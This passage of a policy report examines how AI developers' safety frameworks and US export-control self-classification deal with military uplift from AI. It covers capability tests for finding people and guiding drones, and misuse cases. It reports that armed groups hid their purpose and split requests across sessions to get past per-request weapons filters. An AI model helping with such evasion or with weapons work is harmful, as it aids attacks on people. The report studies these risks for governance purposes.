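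The reported use of Claude to identify targets in Iran supports at least part of the criticism, since the company frameworks still contain no threshold for targeting.

Developers reply that they have limited time and should spend it on the worst outcomes. OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It says it set the threshold high so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that other safeguards deal with lesser harms. Anthropic likewise wants its policy to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most.

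Drone guidance falls short of OpenAI's criteria for tracking a capability, mainly because few drone attacks would kill thousands of people. To be tracked, a capability must be measurable and have a plausible path to severe harm. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy, and existing tools must not already allow it on the same scale, at the same cost or for the same kind of attacker. Drone guidance meets the tests of measurement and immediacy well, but a developer could dispute how much is new because armed groups already use drones.

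The reply is a good reason to put pandemics first. Suppose, in another invented example, that AI adds a one-in-1,000 chance each year of an engineered disease that would kill a million people, which is an expected 1,000 deaths a year. AI also helps armed groups carry out 20 more drone attacks a year that kill ten people each, which adds 200 deaths a year. The disease deserves more effort. But if the disease would kill only 100,000 people, its expected toll falls to 100 deaths a year and the drones become the larger problem. A rule based on the size of a single incident leaves out the drones in both cases because it doesn't account for how often attacks happen.

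Scarcity is also a weak reason to skip a test that needs few resources. A trial with human subjects can take months, but a simulation like the one Meta describes needs no laboratory, and a company could run it on each new model. The first result might show that further work isn't worthwhile, which would give developers evidence for leaving drones out, a choice that now rests on an assumption.

### A gap or a division of labour

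Leaving a capability out of a framework is sensible if someone else has agreed to assess it and has what they need to do so. Otherwise the omission leaves a gap, even if everyone involved had good reasons.

For nuclear weapons, developers and governments come close to dividing the work of judging risk. OpenAI explains that much of the necessary knowledge is classified, so nobody can fully study this risk outside a classified setting. If a model gave meaningful help, the company plans to strengthen its safeguards in consultation with the US government. Meta says that access to materials, more than expert knowledge, limits who can build such a weapon. Developers therefore have a reason not to judge this risk alone, and a government they can consult. The arrangement is still incomplete, because no public rule requires the government to test each new model.

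Legislators also deliberately left the armed forces out of civilian AI law. EU countries kept defence a national responsibility, and California excluded the federal government's lawful activity. Defence ministries are supposed to assess military AI themselves, partly through legal reviews of new weapons. The exclusion makes sense where they do, but few countries seem to conduct such reviews, so in much of the world this division of responsibility isn't followed in practice.

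Neither company frameworks nor state rules cover the help AI models could give armed groups that build conventional weapons, and no developer has handed the job of assessing it to anyone else. Meta calls it an emerging risk, and Anthropic has postponed the evaluation of weapons development under its policy. A company might assume that defence ministries assess this help because they watch drones closely, but a ministry can know the drones on a battlefield well without knowing what an unreleased model would add to them. Its officials might in turn assume that a company with a published safety framework has checked.

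Developers and ministries could both correct these assumptions with little effort. Anthropic already promises to explain in its risk reports how it chooses which catastrophic risks to assess. A developer could also list the weapons it does not test for, and a ministry could then say which of those it will test for.

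## How exporters classify their own products under ITAR and EAR

American export control already divides a military judgement between firms and the state. An exporter decides which control list, if any, covers its product, and the government can later overrule that decision. This self-classification is routine for makers of products as different as solder and radar simulators. It is the nearest working example of a system in which AI developers would assess their own models, subject to a final decision by the government.

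### From the Munitions List to the catch-all rules

The order of the steps matters because a military listing overrides a civilian one. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the EAR, sets out the order in *Supplement No. 4 to Part 774* of its regulations.

An exporter starts with the US Munitions List, the ITAR's catalogue of defence articles. The exporter picks the right broad category and then compares the product's features and functions with each entry. If an entry describes the product, the State Department controls it and the exporter does not need to check the Commerce Department's list. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), an entry that names the product takes priority over one that covers parts without naming them. According to a note to the ITAR, which CustomsMobile reproduces, the product's intended use after export, military or civilian,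 "by itself, is not a factor" in classification.

Some entries cover anything "specially designed" for a listed weapon. The definition is in *§ 120.41 Specially designed* of the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, and exporters apply it in two stages. They first ask whether development gave the product properties "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the performance described in the entry, or whether it is a part, accessory or piece of software for use in or with a defence article. If either is true, they check whether an exclusion releases it. A part or piece of software escapes if:

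- the State Department has already ruled that it falls under the EAR
- it is basic hardware, such as a screw or a wire
- it does the same job, in the same or an equivalent form, as something used in a product that has reached production and is not on the Munitions List
- its maker developed it for use with both listed weapons and unlisted products
- its maker developed it for general purposes, with no particular product or type of product in mind.

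The exclusions for dual and general-purpose development require documents from the time of development, such as design papers, marketing plans or contracts. A firm also can't avoid the controls by ignoring the facts, because "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability and officials can infer it from wilful ignorance. The test is still more lenient than the one it replaced. Before the reform, even a minimal modification for a military product turned an item into a defence article, according to the National Law Review.

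If the Munitions List does not cover the product, the exporter turns to the Commerce Control List. This list has ten categories, such as electronics and computers, each divided into five groups: equipment, testing and production equipment, materials, software, and technology. Exporters first check the "600 series", which holds military items that used to be under the ITAR, and a similar set of spacecraft entries, then work through the rest. A product that matches an entry gets that entry's five-character code, called an Export Control Classification Number. If no entry matches, the product is classified as "EAR99" and usually needs no licence.

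At the last step, catch-all rules can require a licence even for an EAR99 product if it is going to a prohibited user, use or destination. One of these rules covers anything the exporter knows will help certain countries develop or use rockets or drones with a range of at least 300 kilometres. Another requires a licence to send American goods to foreign organisations on the Entity List. BIS has also warned Americans that they may need a licence for services they know will help train AI models for organisations based in China and some other countries.

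The state can also act without waiting for an exporter's judgement. It can send one company an "is informed" letter, as it did in June 2026 over Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. If the Departments of Defense and State agree, it can add an unlisted product to a special series of entries described in BIS's *Part 774*. One ground for doing so is that the product provides "at least a significant military or intelligence advantage to the United States".

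### Asking the state

A firm that is unsure whether the Munitions List covers its product can ask the State Department for a ruling, called a commodity jurisdiction determination, but does not have to. The State Department's *Request for Commodity Jurisdiction Determination Form* (2026) estimates that 300 applicants a year will ask and that each form takes four hours. When the department revised the Munitions List in 2025, it urged exporters to recheck which agency controlled their products and to consider a request if unsure, according to Export Compliance Daily's *DDTC to Finalize USML Changes, Create Underwater Drone License Exemption* (2025).

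State Department officials consult the Departments of Defense and Commerce before they rule on a commodity jurisdiction request. Under eCFR's *§ 120.12 Commodity jurisdiction determination requests*, they consider the product's form and fit, its function and performance, and the history of its design, development and use. They can also place a product on the Munitions List because it gives a "critical military or intelligence advantage", taking into account whether other countries control it. The applicant should receive a preliminary response within ten working days, may ask for faster treatment after 45 days, and can appeal twice within the department.

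A firm that is sure its product falls under the EAR but unsure which entry fits can send BIS a classification request. It must normally propose a classification and explain it. Under the BIS rules, a classification is not evidence that the product is outside the ITAR, so a company could export a missile part relying on a Commerce ruling and still break State Department rules.

If a part has only minor differences from a civilian part, a firm can also ask the government to confirm that it is not "specially designed". The part stays controlled unless Commerce, State and Defense all agree, so the rule favours restriction.

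### What binds the firm

Exporters must keep records for five years so that investigators can reconstruct a decision. PolicyRisk's *Commerce Seeks Comments on Paperwork for National-Security Import Reviews* puts the number of affected businesses at about 100,000.

Exporters must also look into "red flags", meaning signs that a customer is not what it claims to be. BIS's guidance gives the example of a small bakery ordering sophisticated computers. AI developers often know less than a computer exporter about who the customer is. But a developer that runs its model on its own servers can see what the customer asks for, while the exporter never sees what the bakery does with the computers.

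A firm that discovers its own violation can report it in the hope of a lower penalty. If it deliberately doesn't report a significant one, BIS treats that as an aggravating factor. BIS also gives a firm credit for reporting other firms' violations, which it can use if it later faces enforcement itself.

Even accidental violations can be expensive. Verillian's *Defense Overview*, a sales document from a compliance software company, puts the maximum civil penalty under the ITAR at $1.27 million per violation or twice the value of the transaction, with no need to prove intent. Deliberate violations are crimes, and three people charged in March 2026 with smuggling servers to China face up to 20 years in prison.

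These rules give a firm a strong reason to classify its products carefully. A firm deciding whether to test a model for drone guidance has no such reason to take care. The rules also require the exporter to judge first, which avoids the volunteer's dilemma because the exporter can't say it assumed BIS would check.

### What the figures show

BIS is supposed to answer classification requests within 14 days, under *§ 750.2 Processing of Classification Requests and Advisory Opinions*. But according to its *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2023*, it closed 3,700 requests that year and took 201 days on average. An AI developer that asked about a new model could easily have released its successor before the answer arrived. The *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2025* gives no figures for classification requests, which makes it hard to tell whether the wait has improved.

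Licence processing, which comes after classification, has also slowed. The Senate Banking Committee (2026) published a letter in July blaming BIS's leadership for losing staff and for a rise in the average processing time from 38 days in 2023 to 62 in 2025. BIS puts the 2024 average at 60 days, so nearly all the increase came before the present leadership, but the wait has not come back down. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year in Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) also reports that BIS has engaged less with the public, which matters to firms that need guidance on a new technology.

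AI might eventually shorten the queue. *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, describes a small trial in which Claude Opus 4.8 classified sample products. The model recognised an Nvidia circuit board from a photograph and combined separate parts of the regulations correctly. But it sometimes relied on hints in the questions, and the institute did not measure its error rate. Checking a classification takes as much work as making one, so a model would save labour only if it were at least as reliable as a licensing officer.

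There is much less evidence on whether firms classify correctly. In fiscal 2023, exports under a BIS licence made up 0.4 per cent of all US exports by value, and exports under a licence exception another 0.9 per cent. Some of the rest had State Department licences, but exporters presumably shipped most of it after concluding that it needed no licence. BIS can check only a small fraction of those conclusions. Its munitions division carried out 79 compliance reviews that year and found no violations in 86 per cent of them, but these results are little evidence about the firms it did not review.

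The state often judges an export only after something has gone wrong. In the same year BIS made 3,411 "licensing determinations" for the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and its own investigators, almost as many as the classification requests it closed. Each determination establishes whether a past or planned export needed a licence, usually as part of an investigation.

Most enforcement cases concern who received the goods. From November 2024 to September 2025, BIS reached settlements in 11 company cases, and none of its summaries lists misclassification as the violation. Nine of the cases at least partly involved EAR99 goods. GlobalFoundries, for example, paid $500,000 for sending $17 million of silicon wafers to a Chinese company on the Entity List. Firms like this may have broken the law even though they classified their products correctly.

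Exporters can be penalised for misclassifying their products. In 2021 Keysight Technologies, an American maker of electronic test equipment, agreed to a $6.6 million penalty over software that simulates radar and other signals for testing electronic warfare equipment. Keysight had treated the software as a Commerce item and exported it to countries including China and Russia, but the State Department decided that it belonged on the Munitions List. An AI developer with no history in defence would probably find classification harder than Keysight, a specialist company whose product had an obvious military use.

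Government auditors have examined the export-control offices more than how well exporters classify their products. The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that BIS's funded positions rose from 403 to 585 between fiscal years 2013 and 2024, but that it had no long-term plan for the staff it needs. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) found that the value of commercial exports rose by 7 per cent after many firearms moved from State Department to Commerce Department control, and it recommended better licensing and monitoring. The State Department's checks on defence exports found problems in just under a third of the cases it closed in fiscal 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*. Those checks look for diversion and unauthorised use, so a failed check does not mean that the exporter misclassified a product.

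None of these figures include mistakes that nobody noticed. A firm that wrongly decides its product is EAR99 does not file a request or apply for a licence, so it appears in the figures only if an investigator finds it. To estimate the error rate, BIS would have to take a random sample of self-classified products and classify them again.

### How encryption left the Munitions List

Encryption is the closest precedent for AI. It is software with huge civilian value, and the NSA worried about how foreign armies would use it.

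The first attempt at control was an appeal to researchers. By the late 1970s academics were publishing strong cryptography, and the NSA's director, Bobby Inman, wanted a say in what they released. The American Council on Education set up a study group, which proposed in 1981 that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could suggest changes, which researchers could refuse. George Davida, a computer scientist in the group, dissented. A few years earlier the government had briefly placed a secrecy order on one of his inventions. The plan had the same weakness as today's voluntary tests of AI models, because the NSA would see only what researchers chose to send and could not stop them from publishing it.

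Exports were treated differently, because most encryption was on the Munitions List. In 1994 the State Department ruled that *Applied Cryptography*, a book with pages of printed source code, could be exported freely, but that a disk containing the same code was a munition. People abroad could get around the restriction by typing in the code from the book.

In November 1996 President Clinton ordered the transfer of commercial encryption to the Commerce Department, which then relaxed the controls in stages. By 2001, rules from the BXA, as BIS was then called, let exporters classify some products themselves if they sent technical details to the government by the time of export. Many exporters today need only file a self-classification report. More sensitive products still need a formal classification request, and BIS closed 1,100 of these in fiscal 2023. An official at Fort Meade in Maryland,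 where the NSA has its headquarters, reviews the filings.

The reports would be worth copying for AI because the government learns from them what firms have decided. It does not get this information for most self-classified products. A developer could file a similar report on each new model, stating which military capabilities it had and had not tested, and why it thought no control applied.

But encryption was easier to classify than AI models are. An exporter can read the algorithm and key length from a product's specification, whereas no specification shows how much a language model would help someone build a drone. The government also let firms classify most encryption themselves only after it had accepted that strong encryption would spread, so the precedent gives little reason to trust self-classification for a capability that the state still wants to contain.

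### A general model and a version tuned for an army

Suppose an American developer sells a general language model through its website. It also tunes a version on a missile manufacturer's guidance designs and test results to help the manufacturer's engineers write guidance software.

The general model is fairly easy to classify. No Munitions List entry names language models, and the developer built this one for general purposes. Even if the developer expected armies to be among its customers, the exclusion for dual development could apply if it kept the paperwork. The Commerce Department's BIS has announced that it will rescind its rule on model weights, and it does not enforce the rule. The model is therefore probably EAR99, or falls under a lightly controlled entry if the product includes encryption. Customers may have to guess which classification applies. In *Inquiry Regarding Export Classification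 (ECCN / EAR99) for OpenAI API*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer reported finding no export classification for the API in the company's public documents.

The missile version almost certainly falls under the ITAR, because the contract and training data show that it is software for use with a defence article. *Regulating transfers of AI algorithms, training data and models*, from the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, explains that training data is good evidence of purpose because people select, label and structure it with a goal in mind, whereas basic learning algorithms usually have too many uses to attract controls. The manufacturer's data is probably controlled too, so showing it to a foreign engineer in the developer's California office could count as an export.

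Most tuned models would fall somewhere between these two:

| Product | Likely classification | Why it might be disputed |
|---|---|---|
| General model on the developer's servers | EAR99 or a lightly controlled entry | Little reason, if the documents exist |
| The same model with published weights | Largely outside both sets of rules | Little reason, for a truly general model |
| Version tuned on an army's leave and payroll records | Same as the general model | The customer is military but the function is not |
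| Version tuned to find vehicles in reconnaissance photographs | Unclear | Traffic planners could use the same skill |
| Version tuned on missile guidance designs | ITAR | Little reason |
| Guidance code that the general model writes for a foreign user | Possibly ITAR | Nobody has classified the answer before it leaves |

The classification of the vehicle-finding version depends heavily on the developer's intentions. If the developer planned from the start to sell it to traffic planners as well, and has marketing plans that prove this, the version may not count as "specially designed". If the developer built it for one army, the same weights may be a defence article. The risk to somebody under surveillance is the same in both cases. JD Supra's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* lists whether a model is itself a defence article among the questions that companies in this field regularly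 face. SIPRI reports that countries differ in how strictly they read the "specially designed" test.

Classification fails most seriously with a model's answers. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that export rules already cover them, because the ITAR's definition of technical data depends on what the information is for, not on who or what wrote it. The Law Reform Institute, whose researchers wrote the article, worked with a former ITAR analyst to question models from four leading American developers, using plain requests without tricks. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled technical data for at least one category of weapon. Nobody built the items to check the information, so it may have been wrong, but the test shows that a model that a developer can reasonably classify as EAR99 may still produce answers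 that need a licence.

According to the article, the exporter in such a case is most plausibly the developer, since it decides who can use the model and what the model refuses. Civil liability does not depend on intent, so the developer could still be liable even if a user tricked the model. An expert can need hours to classify one piece of technical information, and must know who is receiving it and where they are. A model answers in seconds, and the user may have lied about their identity and location. The developer could refuse every question in aerospace and advanced manufacturing, but it would lose thousands of legitimate users to competitors abroad.

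Public information is exempt, which covers many but not all of a model's answers. A model may combine scattered facts into a design that nobody has published. The developer also has to judge whether it has done so, and neither the State Department nor BIS has issued authoritative guidance on how to make that judgement. The article criticises the government for in effect delegating a national security decision to private companies without telling them how to decide.

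### Why classification does not measure uplift

An exporter can follow every classification step correctly without learning anything about how much an AI model adds to military capability. The steps establish what the product is, why someone developed it and who is buying it, but they don't require anyone to test it.

Suppose a large general model gives the armed group from the earlier example its uplift of 30 percentage points, while a small model that its developer tuned for an army's drone programme gives it only 15. The small model probably needs a State Department licence and the large one probably doesn't, although the large one adds twice as much. Documents about the developer's intentions can release a general-purpose product from ITAR control, but a general model may be very good at things its developer never intended.

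Classification also doesn't depend on how much a customer needs the help, so a model is classified the same way for a missile bureau that barely needs it as for two hobbyists who do. The catch-all rules do depend on the user, which makes them the most useful part of the system for this purpose. But they work only if the exporter knows or should suspect who the user is. A cheap attack drone with a range of 20 kilometres would also be well below the 300-kilometre threshold in the missile rule, and an American citizen who builds one at home isn't receiving an export.

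The problem grows with each release, because a general model that writes much better guidance code than its predecessor keeps the same classification. The Commerce Control List sets precision thresholds for machine tools, so a tool that became more precise would eventually cross one. The list has no threshold for a language model's skill at military tasks, and nobody could set a sensible one without regular measurements.

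The state can judge military advantage directly through the State Department's "critical military or intelligence advantage" test and BIS's special series for unlisted products. In January 2020, BIS used the series for software that trains neural networks to analyse satellite and aerial images, a task close to finding targets. Entries in the series are temporary, and this one lapsed in January 2023. The case shows that officials can single out an AI capability for its military value, but the entry described a product with one narrow use, and a general model that can analyse the same images would not have matched it.

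Officials who used these powers on a general model would still depend on what its developer told them. In 2021 the thermal camera maker FLIR paid $307,922 to settle charges that it had given the government inaccurate or incomplete information while seeking a ruling that a new sensor belonged under the EAR. A government that cannot test a product itself may not notice when an applicant leaves something out.

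The European Union's 2021 dual-use regulation leaves less to the exporter's judgement. An exporter that knows an unlisted product is intended for weapons of mass destruction, or for certain military uses in a country under an arms embargo, must tell its national authority, which then decides whether to require a licence. A similar duty applies to surveillance technology that could help a government repress people or commit serious violations of human rights or the laws of war, and the exporter's own enquiries can trigger that duty. An American exporter in a comparable position must work out whether it needs a licence and, if so, apply for one. The European duty suits uncertain cases better, because a company can report a concern without first resolving it.

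A control triggered by what a developer knows about its customers would miss most military uplift from AI. Its military provision applies only to embargoed countries, and a developer rarely knows what an anonymous subscriber intends. SIPRI suggests extending such controls to other high-risk users and destinations, which would help with known customers. For general models, a test result would be a better trigger. A developer that found a large uplift in drone guidance, for example, would have to notify its defence or export authority before release, and the authority would decide what to do. Developers would also need a duty to test, because those that had run no such test would have nothing to report.

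## What developers have measured

On 10 September 2026, Anthropic published a voluntary study of how well AI models find people and guide drones. The study covers four Anthropic models (Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5) and two downloadable Chinese models (Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2), but none from other American developers.

### Finding people

Intelligence agencies employ "targeters" to identify and locate people. Anthropic argues that the cost of this work protects most people better than secrecy does, because much of the data is public or cheap but analysts' time is expensive.

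One test used invented social media posts from two protest movements, in Mexico City and Kolkata. In 200 tasks, models had to work out which accounts belonged to the same person and sort people into categories, such as targets, close associates and bystanders. The score, called F1, combines precision (P), the share of a model's answers that are right, with recall (R), the share of right answers that it finds:

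F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Mythos Preview did best at both jobs. Kimi K3 roughly matched the leading models at linking accounts on the easy and medium tasks, but fell behind when people had covered their tracks better. A model wrote the posts, and some of the phrasing was repetitive and unnatural, so Anthropic trusts the ranking more than the scores.

In another test, models estimated where 6,000 photographs were taken, without search tools or location data. Mythos Preview had a median error of 37 kilometres, too large to lead anyone to a particular house, but it placed 23.7 per cent of the photographs within one kilometre of the correct location. Kimi K3's median error was ten times as large, yet it placed 16.7 per cent within one kilometre. For someone trying to find a few people out of thousands, the share placed within one kilometre matters more than the median error.

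Models also estimated where 1,697 Twitter users lived from a week of their posts, this time with a search tool. The best median errors were about 20 kilometres, and Kimi K3's was 26. Always guessing New York, where many of the users lived, gave an error of 727 kilometres. At least one model placed 135 of the users within a kilometre of home. Anthropic attributes 23 of these to luck, and another 95 people had mentioned something like a street or a university hall. The other 17 revealed where they lived only through clues such as dialect, local sports teams and transit lines, so keeping an address private would not have protected them.

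The posts dated from 2010 and had long been public, so the models might have memorised them. To check, Anthropic gave the models only the users' pseudonyms, and no model located the users more accurately than simply guessing New York would have.

### Guiding drones

In the weapons tests, models wrote software for a small simulated drone, flew it, studied the flight data and revised the software. The drone had to fly into a vehicle, drop a payload near a target, or reach a destination while its GPS signal failed or gave false positions. Models had 12 launches to get the software right, or 15 in the payload test.

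| Task | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Kimi K3 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit a parked, highly visible vehicle | 80% | 70% | 53% | 15% | 5% |
| Hit a vehicle moving at road speed | 47% | 20% | 17% | 1.6% | 0% |
| Drop within 5 metres of a marked, stationary target | Nearly all | 92% | Nearly all | 83% | 92% |
| Drop within 5 metres of a slowly moving target | 76% | 77% | 69% | 53% | Under half |
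| Drop within 5 metres of a weaving target in gusting wind | 28% | 4% | 7% | Almost none | Almost none |

Performance fell quickly as the tasks became more realistic. When the vehicle's colour blended into the background, Opus 5 hit it on 8 per cent of launches and no other model hit it at all. No model could consistently hit vehicles that were camouflaged, took evasive action or stood among decoys. With a clean GPS signal, every model except Sonnet 5 could fly the route. When the signal dropped out, Opus 5 finished within five metres of the destination on about a third of flights, while Kimi K3 ended up more than 100 metres away. No model could fly the route when given a false signal that drifted slowly.

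Small differences between the models may be due to chance. Each vehicle setting had only five trials of 12 launches, and the launches within a trial were not independent because the model kept working on the same software. Opus 5's lead over Mythos Preview on the parked vehicle could easily disappear in a larger test, but its lead over Sonnet 5 is far too big for that. The hit rates also include early launches, when a model was still correcting its mistakes, so they probably understate the accuracy of the finished program, which is what an armed group would care about.

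Anthropic accepts that no simulation can replace testing with hardware. Its simulated camera images were much simpler than real ones, which made some of the work easier. But camouflage was easier to achieve in the simulation than in reality, and some real drones carry better cameras or a separate device for tracking the target, so the harder settings may understate what a well-equipped group could do.

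### Which tasks used to need experts

The study's main claim is that models did some things that only "scarce, highly-trained human experts" could previously do. Anthropic had a measured human baseline for only one of its tasks, locating photographs.

Those figures came from 458 matches of the geography game GeoGuessr, which uses street-level images instead of social media photographs. Both Mythos models beat the top 0.01 per cent of players, and Opus 5, at 181 kilometres, was about level with the next division. Kimi K3 and Sonnet 5 did worse, but much better than the third group, whose median error was 1,714 kilometres. The players could look around the scene, while the models saw one still photograph. Intelligence analysts, unlike GeoGuessr players, can search for matching pictures and check satellite images. The best models seem to beat experts at recognising a place by sight, but nobody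 has shown that they beat an analyst using those tools.

Anthropic compared speed on the account-linking tasks. The median task contained about 37,000 words, which Anthropic estimates would take a person two and a half hours to read. Mythos Preview finished its analysis in about 11 minutes. No analyst attempted the task, so the comparison does not show whether the model or a person would have been more accurate.

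For drone software, Anthropic reports no results from human engineers and relies on the general observation that such expertise has been rare and expensive. A good drone programmer with the same 12 launches might have hit the parked vehicle every time or done worse than Opus 5. The claim about experts is therefore unproven for weapons, though it is fairly well supported for photographs.

### From a simulated hit to a real attack

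A good score on a simulated task shows that a model can do one part of a military job. How much this helps a real group depends on the rest of the job. In the running example, a model raises an armed group's chance of producing working drone software from 10 to 40 per cent. An attack also requires materials, and the drone has to get through the target's defences. If these steps are independent, then

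P(successful attack) = P(software) × P(materials) × P(getting through)

If the group has a 50 per cent chance of obtaining airframes and explosives and a 40 per cent chance of getting a drone through to its target, the model raises the chance of a successful attack from 2 to 8 per cent. An uplift of 30 percentage points in software thus becomes 6 points overall. If the group already has the materials, the chance rises from 4 to 16 per cent, an uplift of 12 points. The model's benchmark score would be the same in both cases.

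A test of one step can also understate the danger. The group that lacked materials, for example, would have a 12 per cent chance of a successful attack instead of 8 per cent if the model also helped it overcome jamming and so raised its chance of getting through from 40 to 60 per cent.

How much a model adds to an army's capability depends partly on trained crews, spare parts, and doctrine (the army's agreed way of fighting). An army that needs no help with guidance software might still gain from a model that saves its analysts time, if commanders can act on the extra information.

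Anthropic could get closer to measuring uplift with the simulator it already has. It could ask hobbyist programmers to do the drone tasks, giving half of them Opus 5 and the other half Kimi K3 and a search engine. The experiment would need no laboratory or explosives, and could show how much the restricted model adds beyond what anyone can download. It would not cover materials or crews.

### Real misuse and the new classifiers

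Anthropic's misuse report for December 2025 to August 2026 describes six cases in which people tried to use Claude for conventional weapons or their supply chains: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen.

The group in northern Yemen used Claude Code in place of human software engineers to work on a guided rocket and longer-range missiles. It test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out what had gone wrong. A small team of Russia-based freelancers worked on a swarm of attack drones that could select human targets without a person's approval. They tested the software in simulation and loaded code onto real circuit boards. One of the Chinese users built software for planning attacks on air defences and set its default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan.

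The users in the hands-on weapons development cases already had relevant expertise and access to hardware. They also made an effort to get around Anthropic's controls, which suggests that they found the model useful. But the cases don't show what these users would have achieved without Claude, and Anthropic has no evidence that the Yemeni group fielded a working weapon.

The weapons classifiers that Anthropic added in response also cover high-yield explosives. Anthropic added them because of misuse, not because a model had crossed a certain score in the drone tests. It expects the classifiers to make mistakes because the same engineering has civilian uses, but prefers an imperfect filter it can improve to no filter. The study does not report how many dangerous requests the classifiers miss or how many harmless ones they block, so neither a defence ministry nor a maker of crop-spraying drones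 can tell how well the restriction works.

Users can also hide what they are doing. The Yemeni group concealed the purpose of its software and split the work across sessions. Each request may look like ordinary flight software to a filter that examines them one at a time. Anthropic's earlier safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all. Anthropic banned the accounts it linked to the group, but by then the group had built a simulation toolkit that worked offline without Claude.

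### What the system cards cover

In a system card, a developer describes a new model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic's recent system cards cover conventional weapons only briefly, judging by the cards' summaries and commentators' accounts.

In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced actors with chemical and biological weapons. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic was not worried that the model would "dramatically accelerate" research in areas including weapons. This lack of worry is compatible with the September results, because a model can help a small group write drone software without transforming a national laboratory's work.

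Opus 5 followed on 24 July. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model states that it was not more capable overall than Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. But Opus 5 did much better than Mythos 5 at hitting vehicles. A developer that tested only its most capable model for military skills could therefore miss the one best at guiding drones.

Anthropic published the drone results almost seven weeks after it released Opus 5. The study does not include Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had already introduced in a system card of 1 September. Developers can test a model before anyone else, but in this case the public did not benefit from that early access.

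The newest card, for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out in November. The headings in Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), include biological threats, cyber attacks, alignment and influence campaigns but not conventional weapons, although Mowshowitz concentrates on what is new in each card. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) also highlights safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. If Anthropic has made the drone tests a regular part of its releases, it has not drawn attention to them.

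The biology tests in the November card come closer to measuring uplift than the drone study does. Mowshowitz quotes a result from a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, in which 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. These are opinions rather than results from a control group, but they do compare people with the model to people without it. Anthropic also describes testing uplift for high-yield explosives with governments and private companies, so this kind of testing covers at least some conventional weapons.

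### Tests by outsiders

The most detailed outside test, *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), concerns planning. It gave 20 models the documents that a military staff might receive at the start of a crisis. The models had to write a "mission analysis", which sets out the problem, the limits on what the force may do, the risks, and what the commander still needs to know. In one of the ten scenarios, American forces must protect civilians in Cuba while keeping that operation separate from contingency plans for regime change.

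Military planners wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for the ten scenarios, and an AI model graded the briefs against them. The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, met 62 per cent of the requirements. Across the main group of 16 models, the pass rate was 58 per cent for points that a single document stated outright, 49 per cent for points that required several facts, and 33 per cent for judgements that the model had to infer. Most failures were omissions, which a commander might not notice because a fluent brief with a missing judgement contains no obviously wrong sentence.

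It is hard to tell whether 62 per cent is good, because Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had no human-written briefs to compare it with. A planning team needs a week or more to write one. Four trained planners who graded a sample of the models' work agreed with one another only moderately, so a human staff might also fall well short of 100 per cent. A fast but incomplete brief could be valuable or dangerous, depending on whether the staff using it knows how to check it.

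The results also suggest that restricting the leading American models would have a limited effect on this task. On a weighted scale where a perfect brief scores 1, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.51 and the best downloadable model, the Chinese GLM-5.3, scored 0.50. The difference is well within the margin of error.

Outside testers sometimes have a stake in the results. Scale AI and another company, Data Machines, produced MA-Bench. Meta, whose model ranked first, bought 49 per cent of Scale AI in 2025. The grading shows little sign of bias, because a Google model regraded the briefs and produced almost the same ranking as the original OpenAI grader. Scale AI also released the scenarios, requirements and graded briefs, so anyone can check them.

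Three other benchmarks of 2026 test different things:

- *WARBENCH* (2026) gave nine models 136 tactical scenarios from wars since 1945 and found "severe and systemic capability gaps". It appeared in March, before Opus 5 and the Mythos models.
- *ARMOR 2025* (2026) put 519 questions based on military law and ethics to 21 models and found that they varied widely in how well they followed the rules. A model could fail this test and still guide a drone accurately.
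- *SALUTE* (2026) tests knowledge of military doctrine and news. A model adapted for defence beat two versions of Qwen3-8B, a small Chinese model, on all eight of its tasks.

All of these tests are more useful to an army choosing a model than to someone estimating what an armed group would gain. None repeats Anthropic's drone experiments, so no outsider has confirmed those results.

### Who should run the tests

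In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) propose that an independent body run weapons-related tests on every company's models, as an alternative to judging models by the computing power used to train them. They point out that Ukrainian forces use AI models roughly a thousandth the size of the smallest language models. Chinese-made training data also exists for recognising radars and missile components on American and allied destroyers. A frontier developer that tested only its own language models would learn nothing about specialised systems like these.

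Gupta and Reddie would treat an AI system as weaponised if someone intentionally used it to cause harm or gain an asymmetric advantage in conflict, if it was immediately capable of either, or if it substantially helped with either. A general model that wrote excellent guidance software could therefore qualify regardless of its developer's intent, whereas American export classification depends heavily on that intent.

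Each proposed benchmark would specify the data, the measure of success, the operating conditions and the hardware. A military test might measure how well a system recognises targets when its sensors are failing, or whether it keeps working under electronic attack. The proposed benchmarks would test what models can do, because a model may answer detailed questions about a weapon without being able to design one. By that standard, SALUTE's questions about doctrine are a poor measure of danger.

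Under the proposal, the American testing body CAISI would design the tests. A secure, offline part of the National AI Research Resource, a public computing programme, would host the models. Independent researchers and civil society would help govern the system alongside government and industry. If a test showed that people could build a dangerous capability with mid-range chips, the Commerce Department would have to update its export thresholds immediately.

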